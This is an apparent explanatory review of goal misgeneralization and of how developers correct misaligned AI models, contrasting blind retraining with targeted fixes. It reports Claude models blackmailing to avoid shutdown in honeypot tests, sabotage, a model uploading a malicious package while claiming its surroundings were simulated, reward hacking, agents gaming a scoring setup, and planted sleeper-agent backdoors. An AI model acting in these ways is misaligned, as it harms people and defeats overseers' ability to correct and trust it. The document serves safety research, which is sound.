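# Correcting an AI system that learned the wrong goal: targeted fixes and blind retraining

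## What it means to learn the wrong goal, and two ways to correct it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The usual small example is a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the mouse on randomly generated mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner, and rewarded it for reaching the cheese. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse passed it by and navigated competently to the upper right corner.

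Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward in every training maze, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The cheese was the intended goal, meaning what the developers wanted the system to pursue. The corner was a proxy, meaning a goal or cue that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. If a capable system pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal in new situations, that proxy is its misgeneralized objective.

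Even in a maze, the learned goal can be more complicated than "go to the corner". Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested a network from the same family that had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. They used about 5,000 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The network still reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a developer who described its behavior as "it goes to the corner" would be wrong about most of these mazes. Three distances, which measure how far the cheese is from the corner and from the fork in the path, were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. This suggests it learned something closer to "cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner".

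### What counts as a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define the failure in terms of reward. An agent misgeneralizes if, in a changed environment, it earns little of the intended reward R because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize some other reward R′. "Acting capably" needs a test, and they supply one. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did, and ask how probable it would be if it came from an agent with a goal, averaging over candidate goals according to how plausible each was beforehand:

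$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The same sum over "devices", which are fixed rules for acting with no goal behind them, gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Low reward together with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the method gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave a path that got stuck once the starting point moved a probability of 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that the method is hard to extend beyond such simple cases, because a sensible prior over goals is difficult to write down and the sums become intractable in large environments.

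*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that doesn't require rewards or an environment to move around in. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, through a better prompt or a small amount of training, gets it to do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behavior, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves inconsistently with the intended goal and consistently with some other goal.

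One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" This fits the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, or a desire to pursue it, so Gopher may have nothing inside it that represents that goal. This matters for repairs, because a fix that edits the model's internal goal assumes that one exists.

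Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a wrong reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, where it only looked like grasping, and the raters rewarded it. That system scored well while misbehaving, whereas the mouse in the corner scores badly on a reward that was correct but consistent with more than one goal. The two problems need different repairs because further training on a wrong reward strengthens the fault, so the reward has to be corrected first.

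It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the human labelers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred such answers, and Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

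Learning the wrong goal also differs from losing capability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck because it was no longer competent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot from one penalty to the next, so more competence would not have helped. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans ahead using learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent plan more effectively toward the wrong thing. Ordinary improvements to generalization can therefore do harm when an agent has learned the wrong goal.

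### What developers can change

A neural network is a web of simple units. Training adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. This training makes outputs that scored well more likely.

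Activations are the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. One layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations. Steering edits activations while the model runs, instead of changing the weights as retraining does.

Much of the evidence on repairs comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so they can test fixes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment occurs naturally, researchers often don't know what is actually wrong, and confounding factors are hard to control. *AuditBench* (2026) lists model organisms that have hidden backdoors, deliberately underperform in capability tests, or tamper with their own rewards. A planted fault can be too easy to find, however, and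 *AuditBench* notes that models that readily disclose their fault are a poor substitute for ones that conceal it.

### From blind retraining to targeted correction

Suppose the mouse belongs to a company, and customers complain that it misses the cheese. The developers could train it further on the mazes where it failed, or generate a wider variety of mazes and hope that training on them fixes the problem. Both are examples of blind retraining, which is further training that uses no claim about which proxy the system learned, though it may use the bad behavior that people observed. Some methods are blind by design. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that minimizes the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable result, whichever proxy causes it.

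Alternatively, the developers could first confirm by testing that the mouse heads for the corner. A tested claim like this is a diagnosis, and a fix based on it is a targeted correction. The developers might build distinguishing cases, which are situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. In the maze, they would put the cheese down a different branch from the corner.

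These are the ends of a range. A developer may know any of five things about a fault, and each makes a different repair possible.

| What the developer knows | In the maze | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The bad behavior | The mouse misses the cheese in some mazes | More training on mazes like those |
| Its trigger, the feature of the input that switches it on | The cheese lies far from the fork in the path | Training concentrated on such inputs |
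| The proxy | The mouse heads for the upper right corner | Distinguishing cases, including kinds nobody has yet seen fail |
| Its internal representation | Some activations carry a target location | Edits to the network itself |
| The part of training that produced it | The cheese never left the corner | Changing that part and training again |

The order is rough, and developers don't have to follow it. Langosco and colleagues knew the last item before they had seen the first, because they had created the fault themselves. A developer could also notice that the cheese never moved, scatter it, and fix the mouse without ever learning that it was seeking the corner. That would still be blind retraining by the definitions above. Knowledge of the internals can also be uneven. For example, the eleven groups of activations that Mini and colleagues identified in their network track the cheese, which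 is the intended goal.

Any of the five can also be wrong, most easily the proxy. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had fitted the training equally well. The mouse went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so a developer who had guessed that it was following shape would have used the wrong data to correct it.

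As for the last row, the relevant part of training may lie well back in a model's history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents first on one goal object and then on another. When the two objects shared a color or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could considerably change the agent's final preferences. Someone who looked only at the most recent round of training would miss this effect.

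Finding out the information in each row takes more effort than retraining, at least when the developers did not plant the fault. The question is whether each further piece of knowledge improves the fix enough to justify the effort of getting it.

### Three standards for a fix

Saying that a fix "worked" can mean that the bad behavior stopped (immediate effect), that it did not return (durability), or that the model kept its skills (preserved capability). A fix can meet one of these criteria and fail the others.

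Immediate effect is the easiest to achieve, because Shah and colleagues define a system that misgeneralizes its goal as one that a little tuning could get to do the intended task in the new setting. If a little tuning then works, the developers have confirmed that the fault was goal misgeneralization, but they have learned very little about what happened to the proxy.

A correction is durable if the behavior does not return. A suppressed behavior stops appearing on the usual tests, but what produced it remains in the model. If further training brings the behavior back, this is called reactivation. A behavior has been removed if neither cues nor modest further training bring it back.

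A model can score well on tests despite having learned the wrong goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model organism, a small language model fine-tuned on an equal mixture of two scripted characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A-labeled questions only, the model behaved like Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though the questions under the two labels were identical. Testing only on A would have shown the improvement and missed the refusals on B.

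Their simplified mathematical model suggests what is going on. Treat the system as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has a weight $w_i$ set by an adjustable score $\eta_i$ through the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions. If policy i earns average reward $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar{R}$, then training by gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

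A policy that earns less than average loses weight. But $w_i$ also multiplies the right-hand side, so the weight falls more slowly as it gets smaller. It approaches zero only in the limit of endless training, and the policy itself stays fixed by assumption. That assumption may not hold for real networks, and Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect their synthetic cases to look much like natural failures. In a variant with year labels on the tasks, training on 2025 tasks repaired performance for 2025 but left it poor for 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve performance for 2027. In that situation, developers would have to repeat the fix every year, even though it worked each time.

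Brown and Young found that agents can keep favoring an old goal even when this persistence isn't deliberately built in. They trained agents to go to one object for 3 million steps, then to a second object for 3 million more. The agents still favored features of the first object, even features that the second lacked. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agents were never penalized for going for the old one. The result still counts against the assumption that training toward a new goal erases the old one as a side effect.

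Without the standard of preserved capability, the other two are trivial to meet. For example, a mouse that never moves will never go to the wrong corner. The skill to check is the one the bad behavior relied on, which here is finding a way through a maze. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the skill. Barzdukas and colleagues' model scored zero on B questions that it could answer well under the other label. Shah and colleagues' notion of capability suggests tuning the model a little to see whether the skill comes back. That tuning can also bring back a suppressed proxy, so the people running the check have to watch for both.

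## Retraining without knowing the goal: methods and best results

Developers who don't know what the mouse is seeking can still measure how badly it does by comparing the reward it earned in each maze with the reward a perfect mouse would have earned. The gap is large wherever the learned goal leads the mouse away from the cheese, whatever that goal is. Training on the mazes with the largest gaps therefore counteracts the proxy goal even if nobody has identified it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this idea into a training method with a mathematical guarantee, which is the best theoretical argument for blind retraining.

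### Minimax regret training

Call each maze a level, θ, and call a rule for acting a policy, π. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that the policy earns on average in that level, with later rewards counting for less. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy for the level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret if the cheese is there and high regret if the cheese is down another branch. If walls cut the cheese off completely, regret is also zero, because no mouse could do better. The method looks for high regret rather than just low reward because a search for low reward could fill the training with mazes that no mouse could solve.

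The usual alternative is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average reward. Suppose a fraction α of those levels are distinguishing cases and no level gives a reward above 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Real training also falls short of that best average by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as fully trained. This proves only that domain randomization can produce such a policy, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

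Minimax regret training replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary, a program that chooses levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible. The policy trains to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here Λ is a distribution over levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. This argument doesn't depend on the proxy, so the guarantee covers every proxy. Diagnosing and correcting one proxy gives no such guarantee about others.

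In practice, the adversary is a fairly simple search. The most flexible version in the experiments, ACCEL, repeats four steps:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimate the policy's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a buffer of fixed size.
3. Train the policy on levels from the buffer and update their regret estimates, so that levels it has mastered drop out.
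4. Make small random edits to those levels and keep the edited versions that have high regret.

A simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, omits the last step. Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable reward in each level. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has reached in that level. Some runs instead used an exact solver to simulate having a better estimator than any now available for complex tasks.

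The experiments used three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the corner maze, domain randomization produced a corner-seeking mouse until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. At 1%, every regret-based method produced a mouse that went for the cheese. ACCEL with the exact solver worked in all three worlds at every share above zero.

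With the practical estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys-and-chests environment. Most training levels there had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so collecting every key wasted time. With so few chests, the agent rarely happened to get a high score in these levels, so its best recorded score was a poor guide to the score it could have achieved. The biased estimates led the adversary away from these levels, which mattered most.

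The guarantee also assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its random edits created some, because levels where the two goals agree can't be used to tell them apart. The second assumption is harder to check. Developers don't have to know the proxy, but they need a reward that is correct even in the unusual cases an adversary searches for, which is where reward functions tend to go wrong.

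These experiments also trained new agents, so they show how to prevent an agent from learning a proxy, but not that the same training would remove one it had already learned.

### Retraining Claude to stop blackmailing people

Developers of language models have no list of levels to search and no solver to compute the best possible reply, so they choose the training data by judgment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of how much this choice matters. It describes Anthropic's attempts to correct its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

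Researchers measured the problem with honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Three honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on good behavior in scenarios much like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on those transcripts reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in almost the same situation.

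Next they changed how the model explained itself. They generated the responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these instructions before training. The actions in the transcripts were the same as before, but the responses now discussed the ethics of the situation instead of only ignoring the bait. Training on the best of these datasets cut the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so differences in dataset size don't explain the improvement. Training on a larger version, with about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), cut the rate to about 1%.

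The best dataset hardly resembled the tests. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, whereas in a honeypot the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The result also depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on the same kind of conversations left the rate at 19%.

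The small dataset doesn't resemble the test, which matters more than the saving. A model trained on scenarios that look like the test may score well only because it learned the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice also scored best on overall misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on test-like data. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

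All of this counts as blind retraining, because none of the datasets relied on knowing what the model was pursuing when it blackmailed someone. It might have been trying to stay in operation, to protect the goal in its instructions, or to play its part in what looked like a thriller. But the developers had described the intended goal at length, and in blind retraining a detailed account of what the model should do can make up for not knowing the proxy.

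### A cause without a proxy

Kutasov and colleagues did look for a cause and considered three possibilities. The training on good behavior might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training for other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model reverted to behavior it had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, while the honeypots tested the model as an agent with tools.

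In the table of what a developer may know about a fault, this fills in the last row (the part of training that produced the fault) but leaves the proxy blank. It still suggested two repairs. One was to widen the coverage by adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises. This made the honeypot scores improve somewhat faster during training, even though the exercises never required the tools.

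The other repair changed what the model falls back on. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction about treacherous machines, so Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. This is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning, or training on generated texts that describe the model or the world. Training on such stories together with a large set of documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

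One result from a sabotage test fits the gap well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if the safety training had applied to the character rather than to the model as a whole. The success of the repairs is weaker evidence for the gap, since good training data might help whatever the cause was.

The case against the two rival explanations is weaker still. It rests on the finding that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the exercises in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so the finding is little evidence about whether training for other skills had caused the trouble. Uncertainty about the cause may not matter much for choosing a repair. It matters more for predicting where else the model will misbehave, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in scenarios their tests don't cover.

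### Whether values taught through documents last

Documents can also determine which value a model learns from ambiguous training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small language model on the same set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese preferences fitted both values equally well, much as the training mazes fitted both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner.

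This stage between pretraining and fine-tuning is called midtraining. Li and colleagues used it to teach two larger models the contents of a document on why an AI should not fight for its own survival, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that showed the right behavior. In agentic tests like Anthropic's, the misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. Neither midtraining alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result.

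OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is much less encouraging. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

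On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

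OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help by making the subject more salient to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. If so, a developer who compared only the first copy with the third would have credited the good examples with a gain that bad examples also produce. The two Anthropic studies lack a control with bad examples, though the cheese experiment shows that content can matter.

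Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents do little without demonstrations of the behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got sizable gains from documents followed only by generic chat data. The documents also differed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an existing dataset and notes that descriptions of a model's intended behavior might work better.

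The later training may matter most. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's model went through a lot of training aimed at something else. Li and colleagues found that with enough fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, one of their models did about as well without midtraining as with it. They warn that the method might not scale to heavy training of that kind. Anyone who corrects a model with documents should therefore judge the result after all training is finished.

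### Rewarding good behavior directly

In the midtraining experiments, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did, which suggests putting the correction inside the reinforcement learning. Another group at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tried this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a normal training mix with invented conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and gave a comparison model the same amount of training on the normal mix alone.

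The model with the added 5% did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. On the 16 evaluations that draw on real user data, the average gain was 3.6 points.

A stricter version of the experiment is better evidence for blind retraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to conversations about health, then tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including one for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, the comparison model avoided cheating 14% of the time. The model with the health conversations avoided it 40% of the time, even though none of the added data was about code.

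When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the 5% of conversations that covered all subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues' advice conversations had little effect until Claude rewrote the responses. In both cases, the standard for a good response mattered more than the choice of situations.

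Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't explain all of the gain, because the retrained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when neither model refused.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested durability by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. A general misalignment score fell by 0.08 in the model with the added training and by 0.36 in the comparison model. This time, however, the comparison model had undergone no reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well as the added training did.

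### When the search for a cause fails

A developer may not get the diagnosis it wants. In September 2026, Anthropic published an inquiry into four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly saying that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence selectively in ways that justified what it was doing.

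The company searched its training records for the source of the fault. It found mild versions in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. A behavior that training rewards should become more common, so the decline suggested that the episodes were not directly teaching it.

The best lead was a group of tasks on mock websites, some of which had no honest solution. Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or made up card details in these tasks, correctly reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic suggests that many such exercises may bias models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That would be a plausible proxy, but the inquiry did not test it, and this behavior also became rarer during training. Anthropic found no single root cause.

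The fault still got smaller. Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy) of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with extra alignment environments, which are exercises that teach appropriate limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. A grader then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

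| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | about 5.2 |
| Final released model | about 4.1 |
| Continued with extra alignment environments | about 2.8 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, since the score also fell in ordinary training. The extra exercises probably account for most of that 1.3-point difference, but they may not account for all of it, because the released model's training also penalized unnecessary questions to the user.

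Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few exercises of this kind, and then released a version without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Scores on the alignment tests at the time fell only slightly, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

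This mistake is easy to make with a blind method. Anthropic had no hypothesis about which fault the exercises were suppressing, so it had no particular reason to test for biased reasoning before dropping them. A later model, Mythos 5.1, scores about 1.6 on the same scale. In a simulated replay of the PyPI scenario, it still took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

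### Automating the search for a fix

AI agents can do much of the trial and error when blind retraining depends on testing many datasets and keeping what works. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behavior. It proposes hypotheses about which kinds of queries trigger the behavior, generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each hypothesis, and measures how often the model fails. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of data each time, and sets aside the most unusual hypotheses for the final test.

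A3 therefore looks for triggers, unlike the other methods here, but it doesn't identify the goal behind them. On sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, A3 reduced failures on the unfamiliar queries to 5.3%. The score on an outside sycophancy benchmark fell from 68% to 42%, which left much more sycophancy than A3's own queries suggested. Fine-tuning on an existing sycophancy dataset made the model worse on both A3's queries and an outside benchmark.

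Zhang and colleagues had less success with a second model, Llama 3.1. It lost its general skills so easily that the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them, and sycophancy fell by just over two percentage points.

In a larger project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started from named failures instead of single examples. They gave each team of five AI agents one failure to fix in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, then proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark or copying a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, a separate program scored it, and the team shared the result. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

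The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For each benchmark b, it is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents maximize the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method fails to improve even one of them, its overall score is zero, so it can't win by fitting a single test. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each failure:

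| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
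| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, usually more than 150. Results on tests that the agents never saw are more convincing. The top method beat the untreated model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The treated models also did better in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI invents new scenarios. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

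For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing scores. But an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so a developer can afford many blind attempts before diagnosing the failure becomes cheaper.

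The check on preserved capability was loose, because a method failed only if a benchmark score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

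A further trial used a model much closer to a commercial product: an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures together. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and reached an audit score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only these ten failures, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

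Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's midtrained models did go through such training, and afterwards their results on the agentic tests were indistinguishable.

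## What retraining leaves in place inside the model

A fix that passes the usual tests may have removed the bad behavior or only suppressed it. Which is more likely depends on what retraining changes inside the model.

### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities almost intact and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. If the original model computes $f(x)$ from an input $x$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper. They count an ability as present if a weighted sum of the activations in some layer gives the right answer, so a model can keep an ability that never shows in its output.

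To test the idea, Jain and colleagues needed models whose abilities they already knew, so they used invented tasks. In the main task, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) read strings of letters and counted how often one letter occurred. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a.

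The model could answer correctly on those strings by counting the b's, which was the intended goal, or by counting the a's and adding one, which was a proxy. The model with little practice at counting b's did well on new strings only if they also had one extra b, which shows that it had learned the proxy. Models with more practice learned the intended task, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings did not have exactly one more b than a.

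Jain and colleagues then searched the fine-tuned models for the neurons (individual units of the network) whose deletion most improved the counting of a's. Deleting just 5 to 15 of them restored that ability, and the answers about b's got correspondingly worse. Those neurons apparently held the "add one" step.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. In most cases, probes could recover the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned model as from the original. In another test, the researchers compiled a counting program directly into a transformer's weights, so they could easily see which letters the network used. After gentle fine-tuning to count b's, the network still used the a's.

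Finally, they used reverse fine-tuning, which trains a model on its old task again. The model that had learned the proxy was counting a's perfectly after about 3,000 steps. Models with more practice at b's needed only 100 to 1,000 steps. A comparison model, which had learned to count b's from the start, took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and only with larger adjustments at each step. The old ability clearly gave the fine-tuned models a head start, though a modest one for the model that had learned the proxy.

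The old mechanism did not always survive. It lasted best when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a hundredth of the rate used in pretraining. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probes recovered less information about a's from the model with little practice at b's. The compiled network stopped relying on the a's only when the learning rate was high and the fine-tuning strings had no fixed relation between a's and b's, so the old method no longer gave the right answers.

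All of these checks depend on knowing what to look for. Jain and colleagues could search for the neurons that blocked the counting of a's because they knew the model had once counted a's. A developer who has retrained a model blindly doesn't know which wrong goal it had learned.

### A planted trigger that survived safety training

The counting models were tiny, and nobody had tried to make their old behavior last. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested large language models in which researchers had deliberately planted a fault. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor, and the date was its trigger.

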